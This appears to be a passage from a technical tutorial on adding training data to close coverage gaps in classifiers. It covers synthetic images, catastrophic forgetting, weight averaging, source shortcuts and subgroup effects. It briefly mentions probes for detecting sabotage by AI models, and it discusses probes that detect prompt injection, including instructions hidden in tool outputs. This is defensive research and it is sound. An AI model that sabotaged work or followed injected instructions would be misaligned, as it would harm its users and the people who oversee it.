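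The number of training examples can matter more than the number of scenario families they come from. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage, varied the number of families from 1 to 28 while keeping the number of examples fixed. Adding families helped little, but increasing the number of examples raised AUROC for every probe.

Variety can help a lot when it targets the cause of the failure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing only the writing style lowered probes' accuracy to chance, and adding varied styles to the training data restored nearly perfect detection. This fits the result for obedience. A few hundred examples where a shortcut fails might be enough to correct it, whereas a hundred different scenarios provide no evidence against it if it works in all of them.

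### Generated images and borrowed ones

If real examples of a regime are hard to get, a developer can generate synthetic ones. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, argue that this can close a gap only if the generator draws on information that the training set lacks. A generator trained on the developer's own daylight photographs has no information about how things look at night. Its images may still smooth the classifier's decisions somewhat, but the paper cites studies in which such data did at most modestly better than repeating rare examples. A generator that has learned from another hospital's scans, or from a large part of the internet, could supply the missing information.

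Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, tried this with chest CT scans, classifying patients as healthy or having COVID-19. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on real scans and used it to generate 40,000 slices (single cross-sections), 2,000 for each combination of sex, five age groups and the two diagnoses. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing, across the ten sex and age groups.

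| Training data | Average MCC | Worst-group MCC |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| All real slices and 40,000 generated | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 generated | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 500 real and 40,000 generated | 0.70 | 0.16 |

The generated slices helped when there were plenty of real ones. The researchers say that adding them to only 500 real slices made the classifier worse, because the generator's quirks outweighed the small amount of real data. But they compared this classifier with one trained on all 58,499 real slices, not one trained on the same 500. Adding generated slices to the 500 might have helped, but not enough to match the full dataset.

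The gains with more real data may also be overestimated. The generator learned from 62,829 further real slices, and the test images for this experiment came from that same part of the data, so the generated slices could have carried information about the test patients. A hospital using the generator on new patients would not have this advantage.

Performance also depends on how closely the added images match the task. *RailSyn* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six pools of images for training detectors of foreign objects on railway lines. Each comparison added 500 images from one pool to 398 real images. The table gives the change in average precision for each of two detectors under the more lenient of two scoring rules, and the average change across both detectors and both rules.

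| Added pool | DEIM | YOLO11 | Average of four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RailSyn, generated with planned object positions | +5.1 | +4.7 | +3.7 |
| Railway images from Stable Diffusion | +3.9 | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| Images from the generator Nano Banana | +2.9 | +3.5 | +1.7 |
| RFOD23, an existing railway dataset | +1.7 | +3.6 | +1.4 |
| SODA10M, a driving dataset | +3.7 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| STL-10, general photographs | +4.4 | −4.0 | −0.4 |

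On average, only the pools made for the railway task helped. The general photographs raised the DEIM detector's score by more than most of the railway pools did, but they lowered the YOLO11 detector's score by 4 points. The test set has only 102 images, so differences of a point or two between pools could easily be chance.

The best amount also depended on the detector. Under the stricter rule, YOLO12 scored 37.6 with real images alone, 42.5 with 100 RailSyn images added, and 36.0 with 400. Hao and colleagues report an average gain of 3.0 points across nine detectors, but they chose the best amount for each detector using the same 102 images on which they measured the gain. With 500 images added for every detector, the average gain is 2.2 points. A developer should choose the amount on separate validation data, because picking the best of five results on the test set overstates how well a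 method works.

### Training on old and new data together

When a developer trains on both kinds of data at once, the loss is a weighted average:

$$L = (1-s)\,L_{\text{old}} + s\,L_{\text{new}}.$$

Here $s$ is the new examples' share of the training set, and the right value varies from case to case. In the invented cow example, a classifier that already had the right feature available needed about 1.7% counterexamples. Min and colleagues needed far less, while the new questions for the lie-detection probe made up a third of its data. A sensible approach is to start with a small share and increase it until errors in the missing regime stop falling or errors on typical cases start to rise.

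Fine-tuning on the new examples alone sets $s$ to 1. This saves the compute needed to repeat the original training, but the loss no longer penalizes errors on old cases. The classifier can therefore lose skills it had, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the right answer is always 1. In the old examples both features equal 1, and in the new ones $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0. Gradient descent starts with both weights at 0.

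| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Prediction, old examples | Prediction, new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old examples only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Old examples, then new ones only | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Old and new examples together | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Fine-tuning on the new examples can change only $w_1$, because $x_2$ is 0 in all of them. This change corrects the predictions on the new examples but makes the predictions on the old ones worse. Some weights work for both kinds of example, but the model learns them only when it trains on both.

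Stopping early doesn't reliably prevent such losses. In the inoculation experiments described in the previous section, Liu and colleagues ended fine-tuning when accuracy on the original development data had not improved for five passes, but some models still got worse at the original task. Chen and Tanrikulu report that Liu and colleagues suspected that one of them, a question-answering model, had overfit to quirks of the challenge set. Mixing ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data is a compromise between saving resources and protecting performance on the original task, and it prevented most of the loss for Verma and Agarwal.

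Training in stages can work better than joint training when the new data are much more plentiful and less realistic than the old. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a classifier on their 40,000 generated slices, then fine-tuned it on 585 real ones at a tenth of the original learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Its average MCC was 0.81 and its worst-group MCC was 0.52, compared with 0.70 and 0.16 for joint training on 500 real slices and the same generated ones.

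The order matters because the classifier trains on the real slices last, so anything it forgets should be peculiar to the generated images. In joint training, generated slices outnumbered real ones by 80 to 1, so $s$ was about 0.99. The researchers did not try giving the real slices more weight in joint training, which might have narrowed the difference. They describe the staged result as matching the full dataset with a hundredth of the real data, but that doesn't count the 62,829 real slices used to train the generator.

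### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model and found a loss on typical cases can try averaging its weights with those of the original. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The result is a single model, so it takes no longer to run than either of the two. The developer can try several values of $\alpha$ without any further training.

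In the two-weight model above, averaging the weights only gives predictions halfway between those of the two models. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights are 0.75 and 0.5, and the predictions are 1.25 for old examples and 0.75 for new ones. Averaging can work better in large networks. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman and colleagues started with broadly trained image models, which perform well under distribution shift, and fine-tuned them for particular tasks. Fine-tuning gave high accuracy on data like the fine-tuning set. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights kept that accuracy high and did better than the fine-tuned model under distribution shift. Accuracy stayed high along the whole line between the two sets of weights, which they and earlier researchers observed in models that share part of their training.

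Their original model was broad, and fine-tuning made it narrower. Here, the original model has the gap instead, so $\theta_0$ contributes performance on typical cases and $\theta_1$ contributes performance in the missing regime. The pasting method for unusual object combinations, described earlier, also averages weights, but its results don't isolate the effect of the averaging.

A value of $\alpha$ around 0.5 often works well, but not always. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) presents a different fine-tuning method for which 0.5 was not close to the best value. The suggested reason is that the method moves the weights so far that no path of good models connects them to the original weights. A developer should therefore measure accuracy in both regimes at several values of $\alpha$ before choosing one.

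### Testing for no harm

After adding data, developers often report that performance on the standard test set did not change. How much this means depends on the size of the test. If a classifier is right about 84% of 10,000 items, its accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{10{,}000}} = 0.0037,$$

or 0.37 percentage points. For the difference between two classifiers tested on separate samples of that size, the standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.52 points. The two results could easily differ by about one point by chance. A real loss of half a point would usually go unnoticed.

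Rounding can hide another loss of about the same size. Min and colleagues report an MNLI accuracy of 0.84 both before and after adding their sentences. Each figure could be anything from 83.5% to 84.5%, so accuracy could have fallen by almost a point.

Testing both classifiers on the same items gives a more precise estimate of the difference in accuracy, because most items get the same result from both and don't affect the difference. Suppose that of 10,000 items, only the old classifier is right about 160 and only the new one is right about 140. Accuracy has fallen by 0.2 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is approximately the square root of the number of changed items divided by the total, which is $\sqrt{300}/10{,}000$, or 0.17 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.54 points to a gain of 0.14.

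This difference is not statistically significant, but the new data may still have done harm. The developer should decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, then check whether the whole interval lies within that limit. The new classifier passes with a limit of 1 point, but the result is inconclusive with a limit of 0.5 points, and settling it would take about 13,000 items if the proportions stayed the same.

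The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Two training runs on identical data also produce somewhat different classifiers, so the developer should train each version several times and compare the averages. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 0.19 points from this variation alone.

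A classifier that uses a cut-off needs a new cut-off before the comparison. Average accuracy alone is not enough, as the fall from 96% to 77% in Min and colleagues' experiment shows. The tests should include every regime that already worked and that the new data might plausibly affect, especially the cases where the old shortcut gave the right answer.

The missing regime needs its own test set, preferably from a different source than the added training data. Kulynych and colleagues point out that developers often turn to generated data because they have no real examples of a regime, and then can't check whether the generated data helped. They recommend collecting at least a small labelled sample first. A few hundred examples may be useful for testing even if they are too few to train on. With 400 examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2 points, which is small enough to confirm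 an improvement of 10 points but not one of 2.

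## When added data makes a classifier worse

Adding data from another source often lowers performance. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared chest X-ray classifiers trained on images from one hospital with classifiers trained on images from two. They tested both kinds on new images from the same two hospitals, which should have favoured the classifiers trained on both. Those classifiers still had lower worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons.

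Added data can make a classifier worse if the source of an example reveals its label, or if the new examples differ too much from the inputs the classifier will receive. Even relevant, correctly labelled examples can make it worse if fitting them changes how the classifier treats cases that no example covers.

### When the source gives away the label

Suppose a developer has 100 positive and 7,900 negative scans from clinic A. Positives are scarce, so the developer adds 1,500 positive scans from clinic B, but no negative ones. The rule "scans from clinic B are positive" now identifies 1,500 of the 1,600 positives with no false positives. On a test set split from the pooled data, that rule alone has an AUROC of 0.97. On scans from clinic A, it identifies no positives and has an AUROC of 0.5.

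A classifier can learn this rule without any record of where a scan came from, because scanners and image processing leave traces in the picture. The shortcut can also make the classifier rank clinic A's own patients incorrectly. Some of their scans have contrast or grain slightly like clinic B's, and the classifier gives those scans higher scores whether or not the patient is ill.

Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tried this kind of addition with real mammograms. They started with 5,997 exams from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, fewer than 3% of which had suspicious findings. They then added positive cases from CBIS-DDSM, a collection of scanned film mammograms, and CMMD, a Chinese collection of digital ones. Neither contains normal screening exams, so every negative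 came from the Canadian programme. The classifier was a single trainable layer on top of a fixed network already trained on mammograms. The table gives results on the programme's own test images, all at the same cut-off.

| Positives added | AUROC | Positives caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.737 | 66% | 34% |
| CMMD | 0.644 | 55% | 37% |
| CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 55% | 34% |
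| Both | 0.620 | 53% | 34% |

All three drops in AUROC were statistically significant, but the test treated the four views in each exam as independent, which somewhat overstates the evidence. The researchers then retrained the last layer to predict which dataset each image came from. The retrained model was right for at least 98.8% of the images in every dataset, even though all the images had undergone the same preprocessing.

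Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the added cases shifted the classifier towards detecting the source, but one of their own results fits this badly. They tested the classifier on a set whose positives came from both the screening programme and CMMD, while all the negatives came from the programme. A classifier that had learned "CMMD means positive" would rank nearly every CMMD case above the negatives, but the AUROC was only 0.653. If the classifier had ranked the CMMD cases perfectly and the others as in the table, that AUROC would mean CMMD supplied only about 2.5% of the test positives, when it presumably supplied most of them.

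The source of an image was easy to identify from the image itself, but it isn't clear that the classifier relied on it. The added cases may have done harm just by leaving fewer of the original cases in each training batch. Every batch of 80 images contained 20 positives, and at first all 20 came from the screening programme. With the invented numbers for clinics A and B, choosing positives at random would leave an average of 1.25 per batch from clinic A. The added cases were also mostly obvious lesions, while suspicious findings in screening are often subtle.

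*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) shows the shortcut more clearly. It describes a network trained on malignant images from one collection and negative images from another. On a third collection, the network labeled almost every image malignant, so it found 99.9% of the malignant images but had an accuracy of only 50.5%. When the training set mixed sources within each class, accuracy was 84.6%.

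### Hospitals with different rates of disease

An image's source can also help predict its label. In Compton and colleagues' experiments, 6.8% of images in the MIMIC dataset show pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in the NIH dataset. A classifier trained on both can lower its loss by giving every MIMIC image a higher pneumonia score. This shortcut helps with MIMIC patients who have pneumonia and NIH patients who don't, but hurts with the other two groups. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for the groups that such a shortcut helps and fell for the groups it hurts.

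Hospital identity is easy to detect in these images. A network could tell images in MIMIC or CheXpert from those in NIH or PadChest with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8 by 8 pixels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports a network that identified the source almost perfectly among versions of the same four datasets. Compton and colleagues found that the internal activations of networks trained only to detect disease separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from their training data.

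A misplaced cut-off may explain some of the 47 drops. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, so the classifiers probably missed most of the ill patients in at least one hospital. Adding a hospital with less disease makes positives rarer in the training data, which tends to lower all the scores. With the same cut-off, the classifier would then miss more ill patients, even if it didn't use the hospital as a clue. For most diseases, adding the hospitals with the lowest rates of disease did the most damage.

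One remedy is to discard negatives from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates match. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, this would mean discarding about four fifths of the NIH images. Compton and colleagues found that balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a second hospital had hurt, but it beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had not hurt, probably because it discarded so much data.

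### Testing on datasets left out of training

A source shortcut also works on a test set split from the same pool, so finding it requires testing on a dataset left out of training. Fomin's experiment with malicious prompts, described in the first section, did this with leave-one-dataset-out testing. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.912, from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the pooled data in turn. Probes on three other language models dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points in the same comparison.

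The benchmark's design makes it easy for a classifier to learn shortcuts. After merging two similar datasets, Fomin had 17, six with only malicious prompts and five with only harmless ones. In those eleven, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin trained a version of the probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool described earlier that breaks activations into separate concepts. Let $w_j$ be the weight the probe gives to feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ the weight after training without dataset $i$. The feature's coefficient retention is

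$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0. When datasets are removed one at a time, the weight stays near 1.9 in most cases but drops to 0.1 without one particular dataset. The feature's retention is then 0.1 / 2.0 = 0.05, so nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. A negative retention means the feature switched from indicating one label to indicating the other when the dataset was removed.

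Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 and so counted as shortcuts. Eight of these were not much more common in malicious prompts than in harmless ones. The other six clearly were, so a simple check would have passed them as useful. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out. The number of shortcuts depends heavily on the threshold, rising from 7 at 0.3 to 28 at 0.7.

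Fomin then tried seven standard fixes. The table gives the change in overall accuracy on the left-out datasets, in percentage points.

| Fix | What it does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains the classifier so that a second classifier can't name the dataset | +0.4, but unstable |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
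| Inverse-frequency weights | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weights | A milder version of the same | −0.5 |
| Category weights | Balances the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Removing shortcut features (on Gemma 3 27B) | Sets 22 features with low retention to zero | +0.7 |

The second fix, removing the directions that identify the dataset, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of malicious emails and lowered it by 34.4 points on a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The problem is hard because the same directions evidently help to identify both the dataset and the attack. This is plausible, since a tool's output in a prompt is a clue to both where the prompt came from and what kind of attack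 it might contain.

Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Accuracy also fell by about 12.5 points on average across five datasets that contain both labels, so single-label datasets can't fully explain the gap. Some of the loss probably comes from attacks that look different.

Overall accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points when Fomin left out every dataset in the same category of attack instead of just one, so the results don't show that pooling was a mistake overall. But removing two other datasets of hidden instructions from the training data raised the probe's accuracy on the malicious emails by 9.9 points.

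### When distance outweighs size

A larger training set reduces random error, but adding examples from a different population can make a classifier less accurate on the cases it is meant to classify. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) gives a condition under which adding a source makes the training data less like the target data.

An f-divergence measures the difference between two distributions. One example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average of $\log(P(x)/Q(x))$ over examples drawn from $P$, and it is zero when the two are identical. For any f-divergence $\delta$, the divergence between a mixture of sources and the target is at most the weighted average of the divergences between each source and the target.

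Let $D_n$ be a training set of $n$ examples, of which the last $n_k$ came from source $S_k$, and let $T$ be the target distribution. Let $c$ be the amount by which the weighted average of the sources' divergences exceeds the divergence of the mixture. The lemma is that if

$$\delta(S_k, T) - \frac{c\,n}{n_k} \ge \delta(D_n, T),$$

then adding $S_k$ did not bring the training data any closer to the target:

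$$\delta(D_n, T) \ge \delta(D_{n-n_k}, T).$$

The proof is short. The divergence of the old training set is at most the weighted average for the old sources, which equals

$$\frac{n}{n-n_k}\left(\delta(D_n,T) + c - \frac{n_k}{n}\,\delta(S_k,T)\right).$$

The condition makes this expression at most $\delta(D_n,T)$.

The constant $c$ matters because imbalances in different sources can cancel out. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are surgical, but 60% of its 1,000 training examples are. It can add 1,000 patients from hospital X or Y. The table gives KL divergences from an even split.

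| Added source | Surgical share of source | Divergence of source | Surgical share after adding | Divergence after adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% | 0.020 |
| Hospital X | 95% | 0.495 | 77.5% | 0.160 |
| Hospital Y | 25% | 0.131 | 42.5% | 0.011 |

The original data has too many surgical patients compared with the target, and Hospital Y's data has too few. Adding Hospital Y's data therefore brings the training set closer to the target, even though that data on its own is less like the target than the original data is.

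The lemma concerns only divergence. Shen and colleagues cite a theorem that links divergence to an upper limit on the error, so a larger divergence allows more error but doesn't guarantee it. The lemma also doesn't account for the benefit of having more examples, so experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to predict income level using 4,000 census records from South Dakota, then added 12,000 from California. Accuracy on South Dakotans fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points for four kinds of classifier, though not for a fifth, XGBoost. But the extra data helped on a test set drawn from all the sources, where the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 76.8% to 78.4%.

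Their main experiments used intensive care records from 12 American hospitals to predict which patients would die. Adding 1,500 patients from hospital 443 raised AUROC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420. To predict such effects, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish an outside hospital's patients from the target hospital's, then averaged its output over the outside patients. A score near 0.5 means the two groups look alike, and a score near 1 means they are easy to tell apart.

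This score had a correlation of −0.30 with how well a model trained on one hospital did at another, so it explains only a small part of the variation. Differences in the hospitals' age, sex and race distributions had no significant correlation with performance. At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of all the hospitals left it at 0.842. This order is expected, but the differences are small for test sets of 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died.

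Sometimes the developer has no training data from the target and must decide how many other sources to use. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained networks on one or two collections of eye photographs and tested them on a third. Average AUROC was 0.695 with two collections and 0.702 with one, both far below the 0.913 that networks reached on their own collections. *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization* (2026) reports results for three image-and-text models that detect falls on video. With no training on the task, their average AUROCs were 0.821, 0.883 and 0.939. Training on several sources raised these to 0.912, 0.947 and 0.962 on left-out sources, but this comparison doesn't show that several sources are better than one.

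### Predicting the effect on groups of patients

Added data can raise a classifier's overall accuracy at a hospital while lowering it for some groups of patients. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) measured accuracy by ethnic group at the same 12 hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At hospital 458, every added source raised accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but almost every one lowered it for patients recorded as "other".

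The share of Black patients in a data source, their number, and their similarity to a hospital's own Black patients did not predict how much adding that source would improve the hospital's accuracy for Black patients. Increasing a group's share of the training data had no significant relationship with its accuracy, and adding more of its members did not reliably help. The similarity score from the earlier study, applied within a group, had no significant correlation with the change in accuracy at any hospital. The evidence on similarity is limited, because each hospital had only 11 possible sources and some of the groups were tiny. It also concerns accuracy at a cut-off, whereas the earlier correlation was with AUROC.

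Accuracy tracked the mean discrepancy, which is the difference between the share of a group that the model labels positive and the share that is actually positive. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts 25 deaths, the discrepancy is 0.15, and at least 15 predictions must be wrong. Accuracy is therefore at most 1 minus the discrepancy. Adding data sources that reduced a minority group's discrepancy tended to raise accuracy for that group.

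Part of that relationship follows from the definitions. The discrepancy depends on the difference between the numbers of false alarms and misses, while the error rate depends on their sum. If 10 of 100 patients die and a model predicts 10 deaths but picks the wrong patients, its discrepancy is zero and its accuracy is 80%. The measure is also no use for screening sources quickly, since a developer has to train a model with each source before calculating the discrepancy.

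A large discrepancy can come from a misplaced cut-off, so recalibrating the scores might fix it without new data. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which maps the scores to probabilities without reversing the order of any two patients. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each hospital's best, median and worst added source.

| Added source | Black, not recalibrated | Black, recalibrated | Other, not recalibrated | Other, recalibrated | White, not recalibrated | White, recalibrated |
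|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing a good source matters more than recalibrating, and that combining the two generally works best. With the best source, the combination gave the highest accuracy for two of the three groups. They also write that it improved the worst cases, but in the table it did so only for white patients. With the worst source, recalibration made the loss for "other" patients almost four times as large. One likely reason is that recalibration used 200 patients from the training mixture, most of them white at most of these hospitals, so it fitted the scores to the majority. The "best" figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked each best source by its measured result.

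### Correct examples that raise the error on typical cases

Added examples can do harm even when their labels are right and their source doesn't help predict the label. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear regression with more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit every example exactly, and in their analysis training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

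Fitting a curve to a staircase shows how added data can make a model worse. A smooth curve through a few points on the stairs is roughly a straight line, which stays close to the stairs everywhere. If a developer adds points just to the left and right of the original ones, each at the correct height, the curve has to be flat at each of those steps. The smoothest curve that does this can swing far from the stairs where there are no points.

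Their smallest example has three features with true weights $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. The training set is the single input (0, 0, 1), so the model learns the third weight correctly and leaves the other two at zero. The developer then adds the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. This label determines only the sum of the first two weights. The model chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to $(\theta_1 + \theta_2)/2$.

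Suppose $\theta_1$ is 1 and $\theta_2$ is 0. The new model gives both features a weight of 0.5, so it is now closer to the truth on the first feature and further from it on the second. Which matters more depends on how much the features vary among typical inputs. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be the average squares of the two features, and assume that the features are uncorrelated. The average squared error was $\lambda_1$ before the addition and is $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$ after it. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1 and $\lambda_2$ is 1, the error rises from 0.1 to 0.275. In general, when $\theta_1+\theta_2$ is positive, the addition raises the error exactly when

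$$\lambda_2(\theta_1 - 3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1 - \theta_2).$$

For any number of features, Raghunathan and colleagues write the reduction in error as

$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v.$$

$\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together in typical inputs, $v$ is the part of the true weights that the model learned from the added examples, and $w$ is the part it still hasn't learned. Only the second term can be negative. In the example, the two terms are 0.275 and −0.45, so the error rises by 0.175.

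The formula also implies that the error can't rise if all the features vary equally and independently, or if the training examples together determine every weight. The second condition suggests that the harm should fade with enough data, and experiments with neural networks on CIFAR-10 support this. Some of the networks were trained on added pictures with tiny changes, chosen to fool the network without altering the correct label. This lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the loss was smaller with larger training sets. Adding rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy on ordinary pictures slightly, from 94.6% to about 95%.

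The remedy uses unlabelled examples of typical inputs, which are often plentiful. The developer trains a standard model on the original data and uses it to label these examples, then trains a second model on the original, added and newly labelled examples. In the linear case, the second model fits all the correctly labelled examples while keeping its predictions on typical inputs as close as possible to the standard model's.

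In the small example, the second model gives the two features weights of 0.91 and 0.09, and the error falls to 0.009. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that with unlimited unlabelled data and noiseless labels, the second model's error on typical inputs is never higher than the standard model's. This is because the true weights also fit every correctly labelled example, so moving from the standard model to the nearest weights that fit can't increase the distance from the true weights.

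The guarantee doesn't carry over fully to neural networks. With 500,000 unlabelled pictures, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures recovered from 87.3% to 91.8%, still short of 95.2%. Accuracy on the altered pictures, which the added examples were meant to improve, also rose, from 45.8% to 58.5%.

### Safeguards

The developer has to make the proportions of the labels roughly the same in every source, or the classifier can learn to predict the label from the source. At clinic A, 1.25% of scans are positive, so the 1,500 positives from clinic B would need 118,500 negatives from clinic B to match. It is more practical to take 1,500 negatives from clinic B and give clinic A's positives and negatives equal total weight, so that half of each clinic's weighted data is positive. The scores then need the prior-odds correction. This method works best for small classifiers, since weights have little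 lasting effect on large networks. If clinic B can't supply any negatives, no weighting will help, and the developer should be very reluctant to use its positives.

Training a classifier to identify the source of each example shows only whether a shortcut is available. Comparing results at clinic A with and without clinic B's data shows whether adding that data hurt performance there. Leave-one-dataset-out testing shows how well the classifier does on unfamiliar sources, but it needs a separate training run for each dataset. Fomin warns that this test will overestimate performance if the datasets share a methodology.

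Developers can guard against distant data with a small labelled sample from the target population. *When to Transfer* (2025) describes a method for linear models that adds data in chunks, choosing the source and the amount by how much each chunk improves predictions on such a sample. A developer with many possible sources can first use Shen and colleagues' similarity score to make a shortlist. Scores based on 50 patients correlated at 0.955 with scores based on 2,000, so a hospital could ask for a small extract before negotiating for a full dataset. The final comparison needs test cases that were not used to choose the source.

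If adding correctly labelled data raises the error on typical cases, the developer can collect more labelled typical examples or use the old classifier to label some. The developer should use the old classifier only for the kinds of cases it already classifies well. Its labels are often wrong inside the coverage gap, and training on them would teach the new classifier the same mistakes.
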